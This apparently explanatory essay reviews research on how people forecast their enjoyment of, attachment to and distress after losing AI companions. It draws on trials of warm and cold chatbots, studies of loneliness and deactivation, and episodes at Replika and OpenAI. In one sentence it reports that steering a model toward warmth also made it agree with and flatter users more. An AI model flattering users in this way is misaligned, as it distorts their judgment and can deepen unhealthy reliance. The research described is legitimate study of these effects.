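People also underestimate how much they will enjoy conversations with other people. *Conversations About Boring Topics Are More Interesting Than We Think* (Trinh, Thio and Klein, 2026) reports nine experiments with 1,800 participants in total. In one of them, 100 people in France talked in pairs for five minutes about a subject that one partner usually found interesting and the other boring. The bored partners enjoyed the conversation about 2.2 points more than they had expected, on a seven-point scale. The interested partners predicted their enjoyment almost exactly. In another experiment, people underestimated their enjoyment by nearly as much when both partners found the subject boring, so the error did not depend on one partner's enthusiasm.

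Trinh and colleagues think this happens because people base their forecast on a conversation's subject, which they know in advance, and can't easily foresee how absorbing it will be to listen, reply and be asked questions. Similarly, the researchers found that friends expected to enjoy the conversation more than strangers did, but the two groups enjoyed it about equally.

Before a conversation with a chatbot, the most obvious fact about it is that it is a machine. Someone who judges by that fact alone will expect little, and may then find that the conversation holds their attention much as one with a person would. This resembles focalism, but the forecast is too low. Focusing on one feature makes a forecast too high when the feature is attractive, like the weather in California, and too low when it is off-putting. Whether newcomers overestimate or underestimate a companion's effect may therefore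 depend on whether they are thinking about a devoted friend or a computer program.

The same uncertainty applies to how enjoyment changes over time. Kardas, Schroeder and O'Brien (2021), in *Keep Talking*, had pairs of strangers begin a conversation, predict how much they would enjoy the rest of it and then carry on. Across five experiments, the 1,093 participants expected their enjoyment to decline, but it stayed level or rose. They had underestimated how much they would find to talk about. In one experiment, people chose to spend less time talking and more time alone than would have been best for their enjoyment.

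A new user who expects to run out of things to say to a companion within a week has little reason to limit their use of it. But these experiments involved human partners, who have lives of their own to talk about, and a companion may really become dull. De Freitas and colleagues cite research on an older, less capable chatbot that people found less enjoyable and more predictable over time. Evidence that current systems hold people's interest for longer would not show whether people can predict this.

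In the experiments by Kardas and colleagues, imagining the conversation in detail made people's forecasts more accurate. The football fans' diary exercise did nearly the opposite, drawing their attention away from the game. Thinking harder about the conversations should therefore help people who expect too little of them, while those who expect the conversations to transform their lives need to think about the rest of the week.

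### Expectations that change the experience

In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) studied what people expect of emotional support from an AI. In one experiment, 499 US adults rated how capable of empathy they expected humans and AI systems to be. Humans averaged 6.18 out of 7 and AI systems 2.77. Everyone then described a recent unpleasant encounter to the same chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o. Half had been told it was a person who worked for a support hotline.

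Afterwards, people rated the empathy they received from 0 to 100, where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected". Those who knew they had been talking to an AI averaged 71.9, and those who thought it was a person averaged 65.5. Both groups talked to the same chatbot, so the difference came from what they believed about it, apparently because people expected less empathy from an AI and that lower expectation was easier to exceed.

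The 71.9 figure is not a measured forecasting error, because people gave one rating after the conversation and had to remember or reconstruct what they had expected. The earlier question was about what AI systems can do in general, not how this conversation would feel. People who thought they were talking to a human expected 6.18 out of 7 from a human, which left almost no room for a pleasant surprise, yet they still reported one. Their ratings probably reflect in part how much they liked the conversation.

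Other experiments by Raveendhran and Foulk suggest that expectations can change how support actually feels. In one, 600 people imagined that a supervisor had been rude to them, then heard the same recorded message of support. Some believed it came from a coworker and others believed it came from an AI. Those who believed it came from an AI worried less about being judged (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale) and felt less anxious (3.19 against 3.73). In a later experiment with real exchanges, people supported by an AI again worried less about being judged, but they did not feel better overall than people supported by a human.

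Forecasts about companions are hard to test in the usual way because the forecast may change the experience, whereas a fan's forecast doesn't affect how a football game turns out. People may feel comfortable with a companion partly because they believe it cannot judge them, and ordinary kindness may impress them because they expected little empathy. If researchers or companies persuade people to expect more, they could change the experience as well as the accuracy of the forecast. Raveendhran and Foulk think that expectations of AI may rise as people gain experience, which would make people less likely to be surprised.

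### Why relief cannot stand in for dependence

Current evidence suggests that people who try a chatbot for 15 minutes either underestimate how much it will comfort them or predict it about correctly. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that inflated hopes lead people into dependence. But underestimating comfort does not obviously lead to dependence either. De Freitas and colleagues point out that people who expect little from companions may avoid them altogether, in which case the error would protect them from dependence but they would miss out on some relief.

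Incidental use avoids that barrier, because a person who would never download a companion app can still discover that an assistant is good at listening. Shi and colleagues argue that a good experience like this changes what people believe about AI and makes them more likely to turn to it next time. If so, low expectations would not keep the person away, and the surprise might even strengthen the effect. The argument is plausible and consistent with the 28-day trial, but the trial did not test whether surprise was the cause.

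Participants in the chatbot experiments predicted how they would feel just after a conversation. None of the experiments measured a forecast of dependence, such as how people would feel without a conversation or whether they could cut down. A new smoker might predict quite accurately how pleasant a cigarette will be and still have no idea how hard it will be to quit.

The experiments also recruited paid participants, who had not chosen to use a companion. In a preliminary survey of 42 people by De Freitas and colleagues, nobody mentioned AI companions as a way of coping with loneliness. People who seek one out probably expect more from it than these participants do. The general population can therefore underestimate the benefit on average even if the people who choose to start overestimate it. Suppose that five people would each gain 5 points of comfort from a companion, and that they predict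 gains of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8. Their average forecast is 4, which is one point too low. If only the person who expects 8 signs up, the only user has overestimated the gain by three points.

Averages can also mislead because most people who use a companion may never become dependent, and a study of average relief reveals little about the few who do. Even if those few say they were surprised, that would not prove that people's forecasts are biased. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users will become so attached that losing the companion would cause them 60 points of pain, while the other 80 would feel 10 points. The average is 20 points, and if everyone predicts exactly that, the group's average error is zero. Yet the 20 who became attached each underestimated the pain by 40 points and could truthfully say that it surprised them.

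### A study that would measure it

To measure errors about dependence, researchers would have to collect forecasts before people's first conversation with a companion and then follow them for several months. Existing studies each do only part of this. De Freitas and colleagues compared forecasts with outcomes, but only for loneliness around the time of a conversation. The trial that Shi and colleagues describe measured changes in whom people would rather talk to. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a study of chatbot use and loneliness among more than 2,000 adults over 12 months.

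They could recruit people who have decided to try a companion but have not yet opened one, along with people who use a general assistant only for practical tasks. The second group would cover incidental use. Both groups would answer questions about comfort and attachment separately:

- how much better they will feel just after a conversation, and how they will feel in general, in six months
- how many minutes a day they will use it
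- how much they will miss it during a week without it
- how likely they are to try to cut down and fail

Each question would specify whether it concerned the companion or life in general, since the dispute over impact bias centered on confusion between the two. The researchers would collect forecasts again after one month and three months, to separate errors people make when starting to use a companion from errors they make when continuing. A random half of the participants would make no forecasts, because predicting one's own dependence might make a person more careful.

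Phone records would measure the minutes of use, as they did for Allcott and colleagues. Missing the companion is harder to measure, because asking people how much they would miss it would produce another forecast. The researchers could instead ask randomly chosen participants to go without it for a week and rate their distress each day, much as economists have paid people to deactivate social media accounts. They would also need to follow people who gave up the companion after a few days. If they counted only those still using it at six months, attachment would look more common, and forecasts of it lower, than they really were.

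The researchers could use these answers to estimate α, the strength of projection bias. Rearranging the formula gives α = (future value − forecast) ÷ (future value − today's value). For the woman in the earlier example, that is (60 − 30) ÷ (60 − 10) = 0.6. The estimate would mean little for people whose feelings had hardly changed, because the denominator would be close to zero. It would also include the effect of anything else that lowered the forecast, such as the belief that only other people get attached.

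Finding that people mispredict their attachment to a companion would not show that the error causes dependence. Nor would finding that people with larger errors became more dependent, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome. If two people make the same forecast and one becomes far more attached, that person automatically has the larger underestimate. The correlation is therefore almost guaranteed, even if forecasts have no influence on anyone.

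To find out whether forecasts matter, the researchers would have to change some participants' forecasts. Before the first conversation, they could show a random half of the participants how people who started six months earlier had fared, including those who had since stopped. A predecessor's rating helped the speed daters in the same way, and here the ratings would cover the whole period the newcomer was trying to predict. The researchers could then compare how many people in each half set limits and how many had become dependent six months later.

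Such a study would have to be large. If 5% of users became dependent without the information and 3% did with it, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those percentages are assumptions, since nobody has a good estimate of how many new users become dependent. If the information made forecasts more accurate but just as many people became dependent, the forecasting error would be real but would not be causing the dependence.

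## How liking, attachment and reliance change over weeks of use

To forecast life with an AI companion accurately, a new user would have to predict several feelings that change in different ways. In a four-week trial with about 2,000 British adults, people found a friendly AI slightly less engaging over time, yet they became sadder when the conversations ended. Studies of loneliness have had mixed results on whether weeks of chatbot use do any lasting good, and a large French experiment found that they did harm. None of this research compared people's forecasts with their later feelings, so it can't show how accurate those forecasts were.

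### An AI with adjustable warmth

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) wanted to vary how friendly an AI was while changing as little else as possible. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and modify. While such a model works out a reply, it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers. The researchers looked for one further list, called a steering vector, that would make the replies friendlier when they added it. If h is the model's own list and v is the steering vector, the altered model works with

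h + λv

The number λ sets the strength of the vector v. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it gets the full vector, and at −1 the researchers subtract the vector, which makes the replies formal and distant. To find v, they took about 16,000 pairs, each with one friendly and one distant reply, and adjusted v until adding it made the friendly reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant one more likely.

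With a positive λ, the model joked, talked as if it had feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user. Kirk and colleagues call this behaviour relationship-seeking and its opposite relationship-avoiding, here shortened to "warm" and "cold". They steered the model rather than telling it to be friendly because users can talk a model out of such an instruction. When they simulated users who asked for a different style, the instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale, and the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

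The vector that increased warmth also made the model agree with users and flatter them more, so some of the apparent effects of warmth may be effects of flattery.

In the spring of 2025, 2,028 UK adults signed up for the main trial, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. They talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five values of λ between −1 and 1, a topic (personal matters or British politics), and an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Participants earned £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, and 91% of those who started reached the end. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

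### Enjoyment, sadness and reliance over four weeks

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. More than half of this change came from people growing to like the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per conversation, or nearly 4 points over the month. Ratings of the warm versions fell by only 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the month.

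Every Friday, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This measures separation distress directly, because the conversations had stopped. Over the month, sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions of the AI. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones.

Most of that rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so it may be a reaction to the ending rather than a steadily growing attachment. Some of the sadness may also have been about the study ending, since it paid them and 93% said they had enjoyed it.

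People felt less connected and understood over the weeks, even as they became sadder to leave. Ratings of feeling connected and understood were 10 points higher for the warm versions, but they fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement fades in human relationships too, but there deepening attachment normally brings benefits.

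Reliance depended more on the topic of conversation than on warmth. People who discussed personal matters were more likely to act on the AI's advice and to wish they could take problems to it between sessions. Their reliance scores were 7 points higher than the politics group's in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth. Whether the AI remembered earlier conversations made little difference to most results.

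The researchers fitted one trend to each person's enjoyment and another to their Friday sadness, a proxy for wanting, to see whether liking and wanting diverged within individuals.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who came to want the AI more while liking it less fit a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction. But this figure is not an estimate of how many people became dependent, because any rise or fall counted, however small, and the weekly questions did not cover difficulty cutting down. The jump in sadness in the final week would also have tilted many people's trends upwards.

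Comparing the warm and cold versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Combined with the odds ratio of 1.28 that Kirk and colleagues report, this implies rates of roughly 25% for warm versions and 21% for cold ones. Most of the people who showed the pattern with a warm AI would probably have shown it with a cold one too.

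The difference was larger between people who discussed personal matters with a warm version and people who discussed politics with a cold one. The first group had one extra case for every 11 people, which implies rates of about 27% and 18%. Discussing personal matters with a warm version is also the condition closest to how people use a real companion.

### The goodbye task

People's behavior can be more revealing than their ratings. At the end of the last session, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Although pay was fixed and saying goodbye took extra time, 44% chose to do it. Sadness about the conversations ending averaged 65.6 out of 100 among those who said goodbye, compared with 35.9 among those who left immediately.

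Some of the people who said goodbye may just have been polite, since many people say please and thank you to machines. People who had only one session faced the same choice, and the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month. If 44% said goodbye after a month, that implies about 28% did after a single session, so manners or curiosity could account for a good part of the total. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month, and those who sign up for a month may be keener on chatbots to begin with.

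The goodbyes are also weak evidence about warmth. People said goodbye most often to a moderately warm version, but they often said goodbye to the coldest one too, and overall the warm and cold versions did not reliably differ. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version.

Participants' plans to seek AI companionship depended more clearly on which version they had used. Those who had talked to a warm version rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek it in future than those who had talked to a cold one, after adjusting for their initial answers. Discussing personal matters raised the rating by 7.5 points compared with discussing politics. In the group that had only one session, neither warmth nor topic made a reliable difference a month later.

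### What a first conversation cannot reveal

Suppose a man tries a warm companion on Monday and a plain assistant on Tuesday. Like the average participant, he finds the companion 11 points more engaging, and he assumes the difference will last. Four weeks later the difference is 4 points, so his forecasting error is +7, meaning he overestimated the companion's advantage by 7 points.

His first conversation on Monday night gives him a flattering picture of the pleasure but almost no information about attachment, because people notice attachment mainly when something they are used to stops, and he has nothing to miss yet. If he assumed that his sadness at the end of the first week would never change, his forecast would be nearly 6 points too low by the fourth week.

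These average errors are small. Someone who extrapolated from the start of the trial would have overestimated their enjoyment of a warm version by about 3 points out of 100. If forecasting errors lead people into dependence, they must do so mainly in a minority whose feelings change much more than average.

People may not assume their initial enjoyment will last. The strangers in the experiments by Kardas and colleagues expected their enjoyment to decline. Someone who expected the same decline with an AI would have been right about a warm companion but wrong about a plain assistant. Attachment is harder to correct for, because projection bias may lead newcomers to expect to stay as detached as they are on the first day.

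That detachment may rest on the belief that the companion is only a tool, and beliefs can change quickly. By the end of the first week, people with a warm version saw it as more of a friend and less of a tool than people with a cold version did. The gap averaged 14 points over the month and did not reliably change after the first week.

Developers can make the same mistake as newcomers because they usually train models on the preferences people express after short exchanges, when warmth is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as the researchers' own model at λ = 0.28. Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, where people seem to have found the friendliness excessive.

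For people who already use an AI companion, their experience with it may predict how they will come to see a new one better than their first impression does. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. The study included no first-time users, so it is unclear how their impressions would have changed.

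### Whom people turn to for support

A forecast about a companion would also have to cover the companion's effect on a person's other relationships. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports further results from the 28-day ChatGPT trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran together. The researchers randomly assigned each person a topic (personal, impersonal or open) and a format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice).

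Neither the topic nor the voice had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. Because everyone used the chatbot, the study can't show whether it caused these changes.

People who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT did worse on all four outcomes, though the associations were weak. The researchers had not assigned anyone to longer use, so the extra time may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have talked for longer, or both.

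Shi and colleagues found that people became more inclined to confide in AI after personal conversations with ChatGPT. The shift was weaker among people who could talk about anything, whose preference for AI rose by 9.5% and whose preference for a human fell by 5.4%. The researchers had not instructed ChatGPT to provide emotional support. However, participants only stated their preferences and may not have acted on them.

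People can become more willing to turn to AI for emotional support even if they do not find it better than support from a person. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather tell a human or an AI about a recent emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Among the 944 people in the results, only those who had wanted an AI rated its support above a human's. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whichever they had originally wanted. Someone could therefore correctly predict that they would find a chatbot no better than a friend, but not foresee that they would start going to the chatbot.

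### Emotional use that begins with a task

People who drift into emotional use of an AI may have made no forecast when they started. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi and colleagues argue that emotional support from AI usually arises from incidental use. They compare it to an unplanned friendship at work that begins with a shared task. An AI is also available at night or straight after an argument, when friends may not be.

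As evidence, they cite an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had started with a general-purpose assistant and had not been looking for a companion. Kirk and colleagues' findings are consistent with this. When they questioned participants before their trial, a third reported using AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of those, 68% had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and only 5% a system designed for companionship.

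Some people open ChatGPT because they want to talk, so using a general assistant does not prove that the emotional use was unplanned. The Reddit users were recalling how their relationships began, and people who drifted into emotional use and out again would have had little reason to join the community. The 28-day trial shows what can happen once conversations turn personal, but not how often they turn personal by accident. The argument convincingly describes one common route into emotional use, but nobody has measured how common it is.

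Even practical use may have social effects that people do not expect. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, 84% of whom used it mostly for productivity. They blocked AI assistants on the participants' computers for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after getting their assistants back. The break had no reliable effect on their mood or general well-being.

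Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. The effect was larger for people with older accounts, but it did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. All the participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study probably missed the people who would have found that hardest.

### Loneliness after weeks of use

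De Freitas and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot relieves loneliness at the time, but the evidence after a month is much less favourable. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, talking to a warm version put people in a slightly better mood than talking to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month, and people with the warm versions ended up no better off in emotional or social health. Those who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics, but were no worse off than people who had only one session. The researchers therefore suspect that the personal conversations took the place of something more useful rather than doing direct harm.

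The French experiment more directly compares having such conversations with not having them. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while another group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the second. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot users also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Yet they enjoyed the conversations, so a person could accurately predict that enjoyment and still be wrong about how they would feel after a month.

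Two smaller trials found no such harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not reliably differ in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika users wanted company and support more than the game players did (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference had disappeared by the end of the trial.

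In a trial that UBC Psychology describes, students were in a less negative mood after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal. But only texting another first-year student reduced loneliness, even though the chatbot expressed more empathy than the students did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people also need to give support, and that a chatbot offers them no real chance to do so.

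Sample size can explain why these results differ. With about 80 to 100 people in each group, a simple comparison will usually miss differences smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. With 6,000 in each group, researchers can detect differences of about 0.05 standard deviations. Daily conversations could therefore slightly harm the average person, with an effect that was detectable in the French experiment but too small to detect in the others. The French sample is large enough to make the direction of the effect fairly convincing, even though the effect is small.

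An average effect could also hide benefits for the people who most need company. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study of severely lonely students in China. Those who used Replika became less lonely than those who received standard psychological support activities, and the researchers found decreases after one, three and five months. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC study, says that university students have many chances to meet people, so a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person.

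Longer studies have mostly observed people's own chatbot use instead of assigning it. In their 12-month study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. Isolation predicted more social use of chatbots later, and more use predicted greater isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

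The average frequency of social chatbot use changed little over the year, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. If dependence were common and usually meant steadily growing use, that average should have risen. It could still have stayed level if a few people used chatbots more while others gave them up.

### Paid use and chosen use

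Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to the thing they assigned, but only to that. The trials assigned quite different things.

| Trial | What the researchers compared | Length of use or break | Loneliness or social health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm and cold AI | 4 weeks | No reliable difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Topics, and text or voice | 4 weeks | No reliable difference |
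| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversations with AI, and usual life | 4 weeks | Lonelier with AI |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | 3 weeks | No reliable difference |
| UBC Psychology | Chatbot, fellow student and journal | 2 weeks | Less lonely only with the student |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks and one day without AI | 2 weeks | Less lonely after two weeks without |

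Kirk and colleagues can therefore show that warmth increases sadness at parting, but not that using an AI increases it compared with not using one. Only Fréget and colleagues tested the effect of adding personal AI conversations to people's usual lives.

All these trials also paid or instructed people to follow a routine, so the trials could not reveal whether people had difficulty cutting down, which is the clearest sign of dependence. People's behavior after the payments stop is more revealing. Four weeks after their trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued. Of the 65 who answered in each group, 14 (22%) had kept using Replika and 40 (62%) had kept playing word games. Only 6 were still using Replika when asked, compared with 26 who were still playing.

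For most people who had not sought out a companion, three weeks of daily use did not create a strong habit. In the UBC trial, students who talked to the chatbot were less willing to continue than students who texted each other, but more willing than those who wrote in a journal. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues in which people who had regular social and emotional conversations with chatbots became more attached to them but not more dependent.

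These results count against companions being addictive for nearly everyone, but they do not rule out dependence in a minority. If one new user in 50 became dependent, a group of 65 would include only one or two of them. Continued use is also a poor measure of dependence on its own, because few of the 26 people still playing word games would have been distressed to lose Wordle.

People who choose a companion differ from paid participants in ways that could make dependence more likely. They often start because they want company, and no study limits them to ten minutes a day. They may also get more out of it, since Shi and colleagues found that only people who had chosen an AI rated its support above a human's. But those who dislike their companion can delete it right away, while paid participants have a reason to finish the month. Paid trials may therefore overstate the harm to people who would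 soon have stopped, and understate it for those who would have used a companion for hours.

Studies of existing users capture heavier use but miss people who quit early. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and invited them to a second survey, on average about a year later. It reports that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, through less time with other people. The first survey accepted only people who had used the platform for more than a month, and half of them had used it for more than a year. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen or was low from the start.

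Incidental users resemble the paid participants in that neither group set out to find a companion. The trials that asked ordinary people to discuss personal matters with a general-purpose AI are probably a better guide to incidental users than to people who download Replika because they are lonely. But unlike the trial participants, incidental users are not told to talk about their feelings each day, and they do not lose access to the AI after four weeks.

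## Forecasts of loss and the decision to stay

A person who wants to give up an AI companion may keep it because they expect to be miserable without it. If the misery would have been milder or shorter than they expected, impact bias has helped to keep them dependent. Students have overestimated how upset they would be after romantic break-ups, and Facebook users put a lower price on the site after a month away. But nobody seems to have compared how much users expected to miss a companion with how much the same users missed it afterwards. Public grief over changes to Replika and ChatGPT is a poor substitute for that comparison, because the people who posted about it were probably the worst affected.

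### Eight weeks without a companion

In an invented example, a woman who talks to an AI companion until late every night is thinking of deleting it. She expects that if she does, her distress will stay at 60 on a 100-point scale for eight weeks. It would actually start at 60 and halve every two weeks.

| Weeks after leaving | Distress she expects | Distress she would feel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
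| 2 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 60 | 15 |
| 6 | 60 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 60 | 3.75 |

She expects 60 points of distress in each of the eight weeks, but her actual distress would average about 20, so her average forecasting error is +40. In total, she expects 480 points of distress and would experience about 162.

Suppose that without the companion she would sleep better and see her friends more, and that this would be worth 8 points a week to her. Over a year she would gain 8 × 52 = 416 points. She stays because that is less than the 480 points she expects to suffer, even though it is far more than the 162 she would actually suffer. She expects the gains to take 60 weeks to make up for the suffering, when they would actually take about 20.

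The error changes only some users' decisions. If other users faced the same distress and also looked a year ahead, those who would gain less than about 3 points a week from leaving would be right to stay, and those who would gain more than about 9 would leave despite their fears. Only the people in between would stay by mistake. Better information about grief would not change the decision of someone too impatient to look more than two weeks ahead. That person would stay even with a perfect forecast, because those two weeks would bring about 87 points of distress and only 16 of benefit.

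Projection bias, which can make newcomers underestimate a growing attachment and so worry too little about starting, could also produce the woman's mistake. Someone about to leave judges the future by how attached they feel today, so they underestimate how far the attachment will fade and may be too frightened to stop. With the α of 0.6 used earlier, she would predict 0.4 × 3.75 + 0.6 × 60 = 37.5 points of distress for week eight, ten times the true figure. If she expected no fading, as in the table, her α would be 1.

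### What students expected of a break-up

The closest evidence comes from human relationships. Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues (2008), in *Mispredicting distress following romantic breakup*, examined whether people's forecasts go wrong because they overestimate how bad they will feel at first or because they underestimate how quickly the feeling will fade.

Live Science's *Breaking Up Not So Hard, Study Finds* describes a study of nearly 70 first-year students at Northwestern University who had been dating someone for at least two months. Every two weeks, the students imagined their relationship was about to end and predicted how they would feel two, four, eight and twelve weeks later. They rated statements such as "I am extremely upset my relationship ended". Within six months, 26 of them had broken up, and the researchers could compare their forecasts with the feelings they later reported.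 Comparing the same students avoids the weakness of the older Texas study, which compared some students' forecasts with other students' feelings. One of the statements also mentioned the break-up explicitly, so students were less likely to misread it.

The students expected to be much more upset at first than they were, but they predicted the rate of recovery correctly. They recovered in about 10 weeks, and Eastwick told Live Science that their forecasts implied about twice as long. If distress falls by a steady amount each week, someone who predicts that rate correctly but expects to start out twice as upset will also expect to take twice as long to recover.

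The woman in the invented example is right about the first day and wrong about the fading, which is the opposite of the students' mistake. If she erred as they did, she might expect her distress to start at 100, the top of the scale, and halve every two weeks. Her forecast for the eight weeks would total about 270 points, well below the 416 she would gain in a year by leaving, so she would leave. With this error, people stay by mistake only if leaving would gain them between about 3 and 5 points a week. Exaggerating the first week's distress can still trap someone, particularly if they think mainly about that week, but less easily than believing the pain will never fade.

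Eastwick and colleagues also found that some students made much worse forecasts than others. Students overestimated how bad they would feel by more if they were more in love or thought they were unlikely to find a new partner soon. Both probably describe many people who depend on a companion. But students who had played a larger part in ending the relationship made more accurate forecasts, and a user who deletes a companion has always chosen to end it.

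The study could only include people who broke up. It could not compare predicted and actual distress for students who stayed because they dreaded the pain, and some of them may have been right to dread it. A study of people who had given up an AI companion would have the same problem.

A mistaken forecast keeps someone in a relationship only if they act on it. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) write that expectations about life after a break-up are key to whether people stay, and that a lack of perceived alternatives is a major reason for staying in unhappy or abusive relationships. Those expectations may be accurate. Research on gambling connects mistaken forecasts to bad decisions more directly. People often refuse a favourable coin toss because they expect losing to hurt more than winning would please them. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, in *Loss aversion is an affective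 forecasting error*, argue that people expect losses to feel worse than they do. If so, people who refuse the bet give up money without sparing themselves much pain.

### A month without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family, and their well-being improved. After the four weeks, they used Facebook much less than the people who had kept their accounts.

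Allcott and colleagues also measured how much money access to Facebook was worth to each person. People who had spent a month without it put a lower price on it than those who had never left. The researchers conclude that the usual estimates of a free service's value to its users may be too high, because they rely on prices from people who are still using it.

One explanation is that people had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook and corrected themselves after trying to live without it. Another is that the month weakened their habit, so they came to need it less. In either case, a user thinking about leaving could benefit from knowing that the price they would put on access today overstates what access will be worth to them after a month without it. But only the first explanation implies that people wrongly predicted how much they would miss Facebook during the month.

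The price people put on giving up Facebook also reflects much more than feelings. They use it to hear about events, follow the news and sell furniture, so they could reasonably want payment for losing it even if they knew they would be happier without it. The participants also still had their friends and relatives while they were off Facebook. Someone whose AI companion is their main source of comfort might have nobody to spend the extra time with during a month away.

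The closest equivalent for AI is the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which two weeks without AI assistants had no reliable effect on people's mood. But most of those people used ChatGPT for work and would not have expected to grieve.

### When companions changed or disappeared

Companies have sometimes taken companions away from users who wanted to keep them. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Replika responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning, and companions that had flirted the day before asked to change the subject.

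*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Members wrote about 23 negative posts a day before the update, a quarter of the total, and about 141 a day afterwards, well over a third. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. The researchers read 100 of the posts their software had classified as sad, and 40 of them linked the sadness to the complete loss of the companion.

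Other users were simply angry customers. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321, about five times the number mentioning mental health problems.

The share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level on nearly every day until the data end at the close of February. The community as a whole was upset for weeks, but the researchers counted posts and did not follow individuals, so the data don't show how long any one person grieved. Some users may have recovered in days while others were only just discovering the change. On March 24, seven weeks after the change, Replika let users who had joined before February restore their old companions, so nobody can find out how those users would have felt after three months without them.

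ChatGPT users went through something similar twice. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many of them had been talking to for over a year, with GPT-5. Users called its successors "cold" and "soulless", and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). OpenAI then retired the model from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

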